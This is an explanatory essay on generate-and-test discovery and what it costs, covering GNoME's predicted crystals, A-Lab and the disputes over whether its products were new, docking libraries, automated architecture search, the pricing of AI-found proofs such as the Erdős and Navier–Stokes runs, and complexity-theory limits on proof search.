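Many real filters give each candidate a score, and the laboratory tests those with the highest scores. A longer list of candidates can then help, if the very highest scores are still reliable.

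### GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals

Google DeepMind applied a filter of this kind to crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes its GNoME system, which generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and searched them for stable ones. A crystal is stable if no other known crystal or mixture of crystals with the same proportions of elements has a lower energy.

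Density functional theory (DFT), an approximation to quantum mechanics, can estimate a crystal's energy but is too slow to run on a billion candidates. A neural network therefore predicted the energies first, and DFT was used to check only the most promising candidates. The DFT results then became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of the network's picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

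| Stage | Crystals |
|---|---|
| Candidates generated | more than 1 billion |
| Stable compared with earlier databases | 2.2 million |
| Still stable when compared with one another | 381,000 |
| Already made independently by other researchers | 736 |

The 80% figure measures how well one calculation predicts another, so it provides little evidence of how many of the crystals a laboratory could make. The 736 matches do provide evidence, but they aren't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

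DeepMind said it had discovered 2.2 million new crystals in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023). Two experienced chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), disputed this in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, finding "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They picked ten of the stable crystals at random and found a known crystal with a matching structure for each. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts (a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium).

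Their most serious objection concerned disorder. Zirconium and hafnium, for example, are so similar that in a real crystal their atoms usually occupy the same positions at random. DFT describes a crystal at absolute zero and gives each element its own positions. This ordered arrangement looks like a new crystal, but a chemist who tried to make it would probably get a disordered one that may already be known. Nature reported in 2025 that Johannes Margraf and colleagues had trained a model on experimental crystals to predict disorder. According to this model, 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered.

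Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead developers, told Nature that many of the predicted structures would probably turn out to be disordered. He said the tool was mainly meant to identify compounds that deserve further study. DeepMind said GNoME had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri also thought the underlying approach was sound. They expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, though they had not yet found one.

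### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

Automating the experiments can make it faster to work through such a list. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, mixes powders, heats them and examines the products with X-rays. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it targets that were listed as stable or nearly so in the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals. They had also cross-checked the targets against DeepMind's data. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. If none produced enough of it, another program used the results to suggest better recipes.

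A-Lab avoided some experiments in a way that resembles pruning in a SAT solver. Solid ingredients tend to react two at a time, so A-Lab recorded what each pair produced. If a new recipe would lead to intermediate products already in the record, A-Lab could skip the higher temperatures, because the rest of the reaction was already known. For some targets, this removed up to 80% of the possible recipes.

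The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Only 30% of the 353 recipes tried produced their target. At 58 targets every 17 days, trying all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals would take about 306 years.

The experiments were also harder to interpret than a proof checker's output. X-rays scattered by a powder form a pattern of peaks, and A-Lab's software compared this pattern with the one expected from the target. Leeman, Liu and colleagues argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that a good match isn't enough to identify the product, because a known compound or a mixture of several might fit equally well. They examined each of A-Lab's products and concluded that none was new, and that about two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted crystals.

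A-Lab's developers reanalysed the patterns by hand and published a correction. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirm 36 of the 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive. They also explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the work, told Nature that researchers normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

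By that standard, A-Lab made what it set out to make. But in the correction, the team withdrew the claim that had drawn the most attention, and later work supports the critics' doubts about how new the products were. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that 22 of 35 A-Lab products have a known disordered parent. A program described in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* searched a database of known crystals and, within seconds, found close geometric matches for all 43 compounds that the team had reported. Two of the matches had the same composition as the reported compound, but most differed in at least one element, so the matches don't prove that the compounds were old. Still, the team could have run a check this fast before the robots started.

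Other AI systems have had the same trouble. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with requested properties, and its developers had one made as a test, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites a reanalysis arguing that the compound belongs to a known disordered family. Chemists had first made the compound in 1971.

### What laboratories have made since

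In the clearest recent test of computed predictions, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that three public databases listed as stable or close to it. Working without robots, they melted the elements together with an electric arc and counted only ordered crystals as successes. Eight compounds formed in the predicted structure or another listed one. Three of the eight turned out to be in the literature already, and three were new compounds by the strictest definition.

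Of 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

Afterwards, Di Gianluca and colleagues looked for criteria that take little effort to check and would have predicted the results. They settled on three: a low predicted chance of disorder, an energy below that of all rivals in one particular database, and no computed vibrations that would break up the structure. Eight of the 11 compounds that met all three had formed, and none of the other 23 had. Testing only those 11 would have raised the success rate from 24% to 73%. But the researchers chose the criteria after seeing which compounds formed, so the criteria will probably do worse on new compounds.

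Knowledge of chemistry can help even more. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, Gautier and colleagues made 15 of the 16 predicted compounds they attempted. Gautier's group had searched a single family of 483 compositions, in which chemists already had a good sense of what would be stable. When another group took a similar approach to sulfides and selenides, none of its 15 candidates formed.

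Language models now plan some of the experiments. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to A-Lab that works in a sealed nitrogen chamber. Agents running GPT-5 used it to look for solids that conduct lithium ions, and it made 352 samples. One of the agents' first 75 proposals (1.33%) produced a sample that was both pure and a good conductor, compared with four of their last 75 (5.33%). If the agents had learned nothing, a split at least this favourable would still occur about one time in five, so the improvement is weak evidence of learning.

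The furnaces limited how fast samples could be tested. Each heating cycle took 21 hours on average, and the two furnaces held six samples each, so 352 samples needed at least 26 days, no matter how quickly the agents chose them.

Small sets of experiments can still be searched exhaustively. *The Precursor Genome*, a dataset from July 2026, contains 1,035 reactions that A-Lab ran between pairs drawn from 46 ingredients. There are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs, so A-Lab appears to have tried them all. Combining three ingredients at a time would give 15,180 combinations.

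Proposing candidates has become easy. For *Material Discovery Bench*, the start-up Discovered Materials asked seven AI models to find materials that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. Every model found some that looked stable in calculations, and the best averaged four per run, but only one material from all seven models had a plausible route to making it. In 2025, MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials* described a project that generated millions of candidates with unusual quantum properties, of which the researchers made two. Mingda Li, who worked on the project, was content with that ratio, saying "We just need one really good material."

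### Docking billions of molecules

Drug researchers face the same bottleneck when they look for a molecule that blocks a particular protein. In virtual screening, a docking program tries each molecule in a digital library in many positions in a pocket on the protein and scores how well it fits. Chemists then make and test a few of the best-scoring molecules. The largest libraries now contain billions of molecules, most of which nobody has made but suppliers could produce on request.

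*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares two screens against β-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin and related antibiotics.

| | Smaller screen | Larger screen |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules docked | 99 million | 1.7 billion |
| Molecules made and tested | 44 | 1,521 |
| Hit rate | 11% | about twice as high |

In the smaller screen, chemists selected 51 molecules, made 44 and found five that blocked the enzyme. The larger screen found about fifty times as many, mostly because chemists tested 35 times as many molecules. The better hit rate also contributed, but it only about doubled, even though the library was 17 times as large.

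A larger library can even make the results worse. Docking scores are rough, and scoring errors give a few useless molecules excellent scores. Suppose this happens to one molecule in a million, and these molecules outrank everything that works. A library of 3 million would contain about three of them, which the chemists would soon discard. A library of 1.7 billion would contain about 1,700, more than enough to fill all 1,521 places in the laboratory tests. The search selects for scoring errors, much as AlphaEvolve did when its scorers were faulty.

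Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) therefore suggest, in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, that the value of larger libraries may depend partly on how much the number of such artifacts grows. For the enzyme β-lactamase, the extra good molecules evidently outweighed the extra false ones, but the balance could differ for a protein whose pocket is harder to model.

Researchers can also filter compounds before docking them. The Medicine Maker's *neural networks vs bruteforce docking* describes HASTEN, which docks about 1% of a library and trains a neural network on the scores to predict the rest. This cut the time to screen 1.56 billion compounds from four months to about ten days. However, the network learns to imitate docking scores, including their errors, so the screen is faster but the final list is no more reliable.

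### Training runs as experiments

Machine learning experiments run on computers. Nobody can reliably predict from the code alone whether a change to a model's design will improve it, so researchers have to train the model and measure the result. To filter for ideas that might work in a large model, they can first test them in a small one, which takes less compute to train.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google automated this kind of search. They used one neural network to propose designs for others, trained each design to classify small images, and used the results to improve the first network's proposals. They tried 12,800 designs this way, using 800 graphics processors. The best design's error rate on the test images was 3.65%, only 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best comparable human design.

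The next year, Zoph, Le and two colleagues searched for a small building block instead of a whole network. They tested blocks on small images, then stacked copies of the best one into a larger network for a much harder set of photographs. The larger network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design and needed 28% less computation, so a gain on small models carried over to a large one. The gain may have come less from the search than from people's choices about which designs it could build. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar showed that picking designs at random was competitive with well-known search methods choosing from the same sets of designs.

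Those systems could only combine parts that people had listed beforehand, whereas a language-model agent can change any line of the training code. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a program called autoresearch. In it, an agent edits the code for a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting unseen text. Karpathy then left an agent to improve nanochat, a small language model with openly available code, for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Several of the changes it kept corrected settings that Karpathy had overlooked in months of tuning by hand.

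Twenty improvements out of 700 could be due to chance, because training results vary slightly from run to run. If each of 700 useless changes had a 3% chance of appearing to help, about 21 would pass. The better evidence is that Karpathy found the changes using a 12-layer model, and they still helped when he applied them to a 24-layer one. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 11%.

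Both models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and a change that helps at 24 layers may have no effect on a model thousands of times as expensive to train, or may make it worse. Finding out requires a much larger training run, so computing power limits how many of an agent's ideas researchers can test at that scale.

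## What a result found by search costs

Karpathy's agent discarded about 680 of its 700 changes, and the search still paid off because each training run was short. A search can fail most of the time and be worth running if its attempts are cheap enough. The basic formula is:

expected cost per success = (cost of generating an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose an attempt costs $5 to generate and $1 to check, and one in 50 succeeds. A success then takes 50 attempts on average and costs $300. Halving the cost of generation lowers this to $175. Doubling the chance of success lowers it to $150, because it also halves the cost of checking.

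Checking a result can take more money or time than finding it. Lean can check most proofs for very little money, but expert graders are expensive, and the proof for Schur number five took longer to check than to find.

### The price of an Erdős problem

Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem, a figure that excludes AlphaProof Nexus's failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the total was $105,900, or about $11,800 for each of the nine successes.

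Even that is probably too low. Adding $60 per attempt for the AlphaProof tool raises it to $14,100. A successful run could also stop once it had a proof, whereas a failed one could go on for 3,000 sessions of up to 90 file edits each. If a failure cost three times as much as a success, the price per success was about $34,700. If one counts only the four problems that the system unambiguously resolved, even the $300 estimate comes to $26,500 per problem.

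Two other trials had a spending limit for each problem, which gives an upper bound on the price:

| Trial | Attempts | Cost per attempt | Solved | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős statements | 353 | $300 (assumed) | 9 | $11,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra on 68 chosen Erdős conjectures | 68 | at most $300 | 2 | at most $10,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on OEIS conjectures | 492 | at most $50 | 147 | at most $167 |

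These prices are averages over a whole list. A mathematician who needs one particular conjecture proved can't count on getting a proof for $10,200, because the model may have no chance of finding it.

OpenAI's estimate of $200 for each of its ten August results leaves out the cost of any failed attempts. Assuming failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost per result was $400 if the model tried 20 problems and $40,000 if it tried 2,000.

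### Pricing the Navier–Stokes run

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI charges customers $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so at that rate the run cost about $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. Axios reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost at "millions of dollars", which fits this estimate.

The estimate could be off in either direction. The agents used an unreleased model, and Willison notes that outsiders don't know its cost structure. The token count also leaves out everything the agents read, including each other's messages. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, or $1 if the text is cached, meaning the system has stored its earlier processing of that text. If the agents read ten tokens for every one they wrote, reading added $1.3 million to $13 million.

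The cost here should also include the failed attempts. Across all the problems they tried, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, which Willison prices at $15 million. Since they solved one Millennium problem, $15 million is a better estimate of the cost per success than $6.5 million. But one success is far too few to estimate a rate from, and spending another $15 million might produce two more solutions or none.

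The proof for the Euler equations was much cheaper. If its nearly 100 agents wrote for 50 hours at the average rate of the Navier–Stokes agents over 88 hours, their output cost roughly $40,000. The actual cost may be higher, because many of the Navier–Stokes agents joined late, so they must have written faster than this average.

### Running the same attempt again

The simplest way to improve the odds of solving a problem is to try it more than once. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance and 44 give 99%.

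Attempts by the same model are rarely independent in this way. If a proof needs a construction that the model never considers, every copy will miss it. Suppose the model has a 20% chance per attempt on half the problems in a list and no chance on the other half. The average is still 10%, but repeating the attempts helps much less:

| Attempts per problem | Solved if every problem has a 10% chance | Solved if half have 20% and half have 0% |
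|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 22 | 90% | 50% |
| 44 | 99% | 50% |

After ten failed attempts on a problem in the mixed list, the chance that it is solvable has fallen from 50% to about 10%. The next attempt therefore has a 2% chance of success, and the expected cost per success is five times what it was at the start.

Tsoukalas and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by running the basic version of their system 100 times on each of the nine statements that the full version had solved. They grouped the attempts into batches of up to ten and counted a batch as a success if any attempt in it found a proof. Larger batches succeeded more often, but each extra attempt added less than the one before. Independent attempts would show the same pattern, because a second proof adds nothing to a batch that already has one, so these measurements can't show whether the attempts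 share a blind spot.

Comparing different problems is more informative. GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts on the 68 chosen Erdős conjectures look much more like the mixed list than a uniform 10% chance, because it failed every time on most of the conjectures.

In the OEIS trial, each tenfold rise in the spending limit added roughly ten percentage points to Claude Opus 4.8's success rate. Raising the limit from $5 to $50 added about 49 solutions for at most $22,140, or about $450 each. If the trend continued, raising it to $500 would add another 49 at up to $4,500 each. The average of $167 per success is therefore a poor estimate of what the next one would cost.

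Varying the attempts can help. AlphaProof Nexus adds randomly chosen instructions to its prompts, such as to combine earlier ideas or try a new approach. It also favours unfinished proofs that it has rarely worked on. It does this by adding a bonus of 0.2 × √N ÷ (v + 1) to each proof's rating, which is between 0 and 1. N is the total number of times the system has picked any of the leading proofs, and v is the number of times it has picked this one. When N is 100, an untried proof gets a bonus of 2 and one picked nine times gets 0.2, so the system picks the untried proof first, whatever the two ratings are. This spreads the spending over more approaches, but it can't help if the model never produces the right one.

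### What an idea saves in computing time

People can look for an idea that makes the search cheaper instead of paying for more attempts. Norin's conjecture is a good example because the cost fell enormously while the question stayed the same.

The corners of an n-dimensional cube can be labelled with strings of n zeros and ones, with an edge between any two corners whose labels differ in one place. Norin conjectured in 2008 that if every edge is coloured red or blue, and opposite edges have different colours, then some corner is connected to the opposite corner by a path of one colour. In eight dimensions the cube has 1,024 edges in 512 opposite pairs, so a proof for that case has to rule out all 2^512 colourings as counterexamples.

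Frankston and Scheinerman proved the seven-dimensional case with a SAT solver and estimated that eight dimensions would take 57.3 processor years. Kirchweger, Peitl and colleagues (2025), in *From the Finite to the Infinite*, finished the eight-dimensional case in five processor days, about 1/4,000 of that estimate.

The older formula had one condition for each of the 5.2 million shortest paths between opposite corners. Kirchweger and colleagues added variables that record whether a red path connects two corners. They also added a rule that if a red path leads from u to v and the edge from v to w is red, a red path leads from u to w. The solver can then build paths one step at a time, and the formula needs only about 297,000 conditions.

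They also improved the symmetry breaking. An eight-dimensional cube has more than ten million symmetries, but they used only the simplest, such as swapping two dimensions, because breaking more of them required so many extra conditions that the solver slowed down.

The shorter formula excludes no colourings, so it scores zero on the measure of insight used for earlier cases, but it makes the search much cheaper. If a processor hour costs five cents, the cost of the search fell from about $25,000 to $6, though the first figure is based on an estimate that nobody tested by running the old formula to the end.

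The new formula also led to a result for cubes of every dimension n. Dvořák had proved that, however one colours the edges, some shortest path between opposite corners changes colour at most about 0.375n times. His proof splits a random path into three-step pieces and improves each one, which required checking the possible colourings around a piece by hand. Kirchweger and colleagues used a solver to check the colourings around six-step pieces, which lowered the limit to 0.3125n + 6. In 1,000 dimensions, this reduces the limit from about 375 colour changes to 318.

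The computing time needed for a search for Latin squares fell by an even larger factor. A Latin square of order ten is a 10-by-10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one on top of the other produces all 100 possible pairs of symbols. In 2010 Delisle listed all orthogonal pairs with two further regularities, using a specially written program that ran for 11,700 processor hours. Bright, Keita and Stevens (2025), in *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations*, repeated the search with a SAT solver in less than 1.75 hours on a desktop computer and confirmed the result.

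Bright and colleagues argue that faster computers since 2010 can't explain a more than 6,000-fold speedup. Because they used Delisle's own symmetry breaking, much of the gain probably came from their solver's ability to learn from contradictions. The solver took a few seconds to rule out one case on which Delisle's program had spent 23 days. They also found an argument that rules out the same case with a short calculation and no search.

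Specialized programs are sometimes a better choice than general-purpose solvers. Bright and colleagues point out that SAT solvers, for example, factor whole numbers far less efficiently than programs that use number theory.

### Cheaper AI and cheaper computing

Costs also fall without any new idea about the problem, because AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and two years later it has slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

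Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the average cost of a correct answer (the cost per success defined above) fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder set. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, notes that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so part of the fall may come from investors' subsidies.

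The price of raw computing falls far more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate uses purchase prices and the chips' maximum speeds. Rental prices can even rise. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from SemiAnalysis, reports a 40% increase for the H100, a widely used AI chip.

Each extra yes-or-no choice in a problem doubles the number of candidates. Cheaper chips let an exhaustive search with a fixed budget check 1.49 times as many candidates each year, which is enough for log₂ 1.49, or about 0.58, more choices. If the cost of the search fell 13-fold a year, it could handle log₂ 13, or about 3.7, more choices each year.

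Proving that R(5,5) is 43 by brute force means covering 903 such choices, or the equivalent of about 727 after symmetry breaking. At Epoch AI's figure for late 2025, $1 billion buys chips that can perform at most about 4 × 10^28 bit operations in a year. Suppose, very generously, that testing a graph took only one of these operations. The chips could then cover about 95 choices in a year, and falling prices would have to supply the rest:

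| Price trend | Extra choices a year | Years until 903 are affordable | Years until 727 are affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing, 1.49-fold a year | 0.58 | about 1,400 | about 1,100 |
| Fixed AI performance, 13-fold a year | 3.7 | about 220 | about 170 |

There is no reason to expect either trend to last for centuries. The AI trend also has little bearing on this calculation, since a cheaper language model can't test graphs any faster. A model could help only by finding an idea that makes it unnecessary to test most of the graphs. The work on Norin's conjecture reduced the search by a factor of 4,000, which is enough to cover 12 more choices. Falling chip prices would take about 21 years to provide the same saving. Covering the remaining 632 choices of R(5,5) would take more than 50 ideas of that size, and their savings would have to multiply.

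The AI trend matters much more for guided search. If it held for research problems, a run like the Navier–Stokes one would cost $500,000 after a year instead of $6.5 million, and a success on an Erdős problem would cost about $900 instead of $11,800. But those prices are for repeating what a model can already do. The problems still unsolved a year later will mostly be harder, and the models needed for them may be expensive. OpenAI charges more than three times as much per output token for GPT-6 Astra as for the older GPT-5.3.

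### When proofs outnumber readers

Expert time is unlikely to become 13 times cheaper every year. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, who goes by Mira, argues that finished work also requires retries, verification and human approval. Mira expects the total cost to fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score.

Aletheia's attempts on the 700 Erdős problems show how large the human share of the cost can be. Mathematicians had to assess 212 answers to find four new solutions. If each answer took an expert four hours at $100 an hour, the assessment would have cost $84,800, or $21,200 per new solution. If each of the 700 attempts cost $50 to generate, that would add $8,750 per new solution, bringing the total to about $30,000. Making the attempts 13 times cheaper would lower the total only to about $21,900.

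Formal proofs reduce the work of checking results because Lean rejects wrong proofs before anyone reads them. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts check the meaning of a Lean statement only after the system had proved it, so the experts could ignore hundreds of failed attempts.

Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking its statement. Moshkovitz and several other experts spent weeks on the proof of the unique games conjecture. A mathematician who needed two weeks for each of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October would take more than 14 years to read them all.

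Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some of these preprints would have appeared without AI, so the figures don't measure how much extra reading AI has created.

Once the available experts are reading full time, producing more proofs doesn't increase the number that people understand. Like a laboratory that can test only 100 compounds a year, these experts would gain more from a better way of choosing what to read. AI can also speed up the reading, as it did for Moshkovitz.

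## What separates the problems that yield from those that resist

Some of the questions in the earlier sections remain open despite every search so far. The table compares them with others that people and programs have settled.

| Question | Type of claim | Raw search | What shrank it | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours | No exception exists | Infinitely many maps | A finite list of configurations | Coq | Proved |
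| Pythagorean triples up to 7,825 | No colouring exists | 10^2,355 colourings | Early contradictions | Certificate | Proved |
| R(4,5) ≤ 25 | No graph exists | 10^90 graphs | Gluing smaller graphs | HOL4 | Proved |
| R(5,5) ≤ 43 | No graph exists | 10^272 graphs | Symmetry, but far too little | None yet | Open |
| BB(5) | No halting machine runs longer | 10^13 machines | Deciders | Coq | Proved |
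| Antihydra | One machine never halts | An endless run | Nothing so far | None yet | Open |
| Euler's fifth powers | Witness | 18 million sums | Nothing needed | Arithmetic | Refuted |
| Jacobian conjecture | Witness | 10^334 maps | In hindsight, symmetry and a factored output | Algebra, Isabelle | Refuted |
| Cap sets, eight digits | Witness | 10^763 sets | Searching short programs | Testing pairs | Record of 512 |
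| Navier–Stokes | A blowup exists | No natural count | A published method | Lean | Proved |
| Riemann hypothesis | No exception exists | Infinitely many zeros | An argument about all zeros at once | Lean | Proved |
| GNoME's crystals | Substances exist | 1 billion candidates | A neural network and DFT | Laboratory synthesis | Mostly untested |

### What the successes have in common

Exhaustive search has succeeded only where the question was finite or somebody had made it finite. Finiteness isn't enough, because whether the Ramsey number R(5,5) is at most 43 is also a finite question, and it is still open. The successful searches could also discard huge numbers of candidates at once, usually because a few choices led to a contradiction that ruled out every candidate sharing them.

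Nearly all the settled questions had a quick and reliable check, but there is none for the crystals. AI is making such checks available for more of mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, which people had expected to take years.

Problems are also easier to search when parts of an answer can be confirmed separately. If each dial of a three-dial lock clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries instead of 1,000. With 20 dials, the clicks cut the maximum from 10^20 tries to 200. AlphaEvolve's scorers work a little like the clicks. So does Lean when somebody has split a proof into steps, though finding the right steps may still be the hardest part. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses about 29,500 smaller theorems, each of which Lean can check separately.

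Each open question lacks at least one of these advantages. For R(5,5), contradictions appear too late to prune much of the search, and nobody knows how to split the question of whether Antihydra halts into parts.

A problem that resists one kind of search may yield to another approach, as happened with colouring the plane. The task is to colour every point so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that this takes between four and seven colours. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey found a set of 1,581 points that needs five, and Jaan Parts later reduced it to 509.

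In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) explains how OpenAI proved that year that the plane needs at least six colours. The proof first shows that any five-colouring could be turned into a better-behaved one, which is measurable in a weak sense (roughly, each colour has a well-defined area), and then shows that no such colouring exists. Gasarch had assumed that OpenAI's model had instead found a larger set of points. A 1951 theorem by de Bruijn and Erdős implies that some finite set of points must also need six colours, but searches had not found one.

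### Gödel's letter and P versus NP

Another, more general argument is that a search for proofs must fail whatever the problem. It goes back to a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how long a machine would need to find a proof of length n if one exists. Blind search is hopeless, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 symbols. But as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts, Gödel saw that if about n or n² steps were enough (n² is only a million for a proof of 1,000 symbols), machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

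Limiting the length of proofs makes the search finite, so the only question is whether it can be fast. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. A program that lists all possible proofs will eventually find one if it exists, but will run forever if there is none.

The P versus NP problem, which Stephen Cook put in its modern form in 1971, asks whether two classes of problems are the same. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed answer that quickly.

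*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But with three billion users, there are more than 10^2,228 groups to try, and nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all.

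If P equals NP, a program could efficiently find a formal proof of any theorem, provided the proof is not too long. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven Millennium prizes, by using the method to solve the other six problems. Most experts believe P and NP are different, which would mean that no method is fast for every statement.

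### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that is, in theory, close to the best possible. It runs every possible program side by side, and each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. A checker tests whatever the programs print, and the search stops when an answer passes.

Suppose the best program for the task is L bits long and takes T steps, including the check. Levin's search then needs roughly 2^L × T steps. The factor 2^L doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so the search is optimal up to a constant. But a program of 125 characters has 1,000 bits, which makes the constant about 10^301. If P equals NP, Levin's search already finds short proofs in polynomial time, which theorists count as fast, but it is still too slow to use.

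FunSearch also searches through programs, but its language model proposes likely ones far more often than unlikely ones. For the record cap set, it needed about 35 million (2^25) programs per success. Levin's search has a constant factor of that size for a program about three characters long. The comparison is rough because FunSearch learns from earlier attempts, but it shows how much a trained model can reduce that factor.

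### Dean and Naibo's argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024), the philosophers Dean and Naibo use these limits to argue that AI will not make proofs substantially easier to find. They update a 1970s argument by Michael Rabin and James Lighthill, who coined the phrase "combinatorial explosion".

The argument's first premise is that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and that its difficulty can be measured by how hard it is to decide which statements are provable. The second is that deciding this is extremely hard. The problem is undecidable for the usual axioms, and using weaker systems doesn't help much. For whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, a program can decide every statement, but Fischer and Rabin proved that any such program needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n, where c is a fixed positive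 number. When cn is 10, that is more than 10^308 steps. The third premise is that no computer people can build will solve arbitrary cases of such a problem.

Dean and Naibo then consider three successes that might seem to refute them: the Pythagorean triples proof, FunSearch's cap sets and the Robbins problem. The Robbins problem, from the 1930s, is whether three short equations imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Steve Winker showed by hand that it was enough to derive one simple extra statement, and in the 1990s William McCune's program derived it. Dean and Naibo classify all three results as brute force, by which they mean refined versions of generating candidates and testing them. They also point out that each result has a simple logical form, namely that some object exists which a program can check, so a search is bound to find it eventually.

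The record since then fits this explanation badly. The claim that R(5,5) is at most 43 concerns finitely many graphs, which makes it logically simpler still, yet no search has come close to settling it. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros, and Alpöge and Claude proved it. Logical form shows whether a search would finish given unlimited time, which is of little use when computing resources are limited.

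Dean and Naibo acknowledged in 2024 that it would be "highly germane" if automated methods had resolved a longstanding open question, but they knew of no high-profile case. Their examples of such questions included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, both of which AI helped to settle within about two years.

AI still finds these proofs by generating and testing candidates, as a defender could point out, but mathematicians also try ideas and discard the ones that fail. A definition of search this broad no longer separates it from ordinary research. A better defence is that infinitely many statements remain beyond any computer. The theorems guarantee this, but they don't show whether anybody wants to prove those statements.

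### Worst cases and the questions people ask

Dean and Naibo themselves illustrate this last point with prime numbers. Numbers of the form 2^p − 1, called Mersenne numbers, have a special primality test. For 127, which is 2^7 − 1, the test starts with 4, then repeatedly squares, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 127. This gives 14, 67, 42, 111 and 0. Reaching 0 at step p − 2, here the fifth, proves that 127 is prime. In 1876 Édouard Lucas used a related calculation to show by hand that a 39-digit Mersenne number is prime. Trial division would have meant testing divisors up to about 10^19.

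The questions mathematicians choose may likewise be an easy special case. Barkeshli and colleagues ask what determines which small part of provable mathematics people find, and whether one could recognise that part from the network of proofs alone, without knowing what the statements mean. They think chance probably also played a role, as in biological evolution.

People may find only the theorems with easy proofs. This is partly true by definition, since nobody publishes a theorem whose proof is too long to find. But people choose open problems before they know the proofs, so the AI results are a better test. Sernau's version of the Riemann proof has about 76,000 lines, which is long for a person but tiny compared with the worst cases in the theorems. However, OpenAI's model failed on more than 90% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried in October. Some of those may have no short proof.

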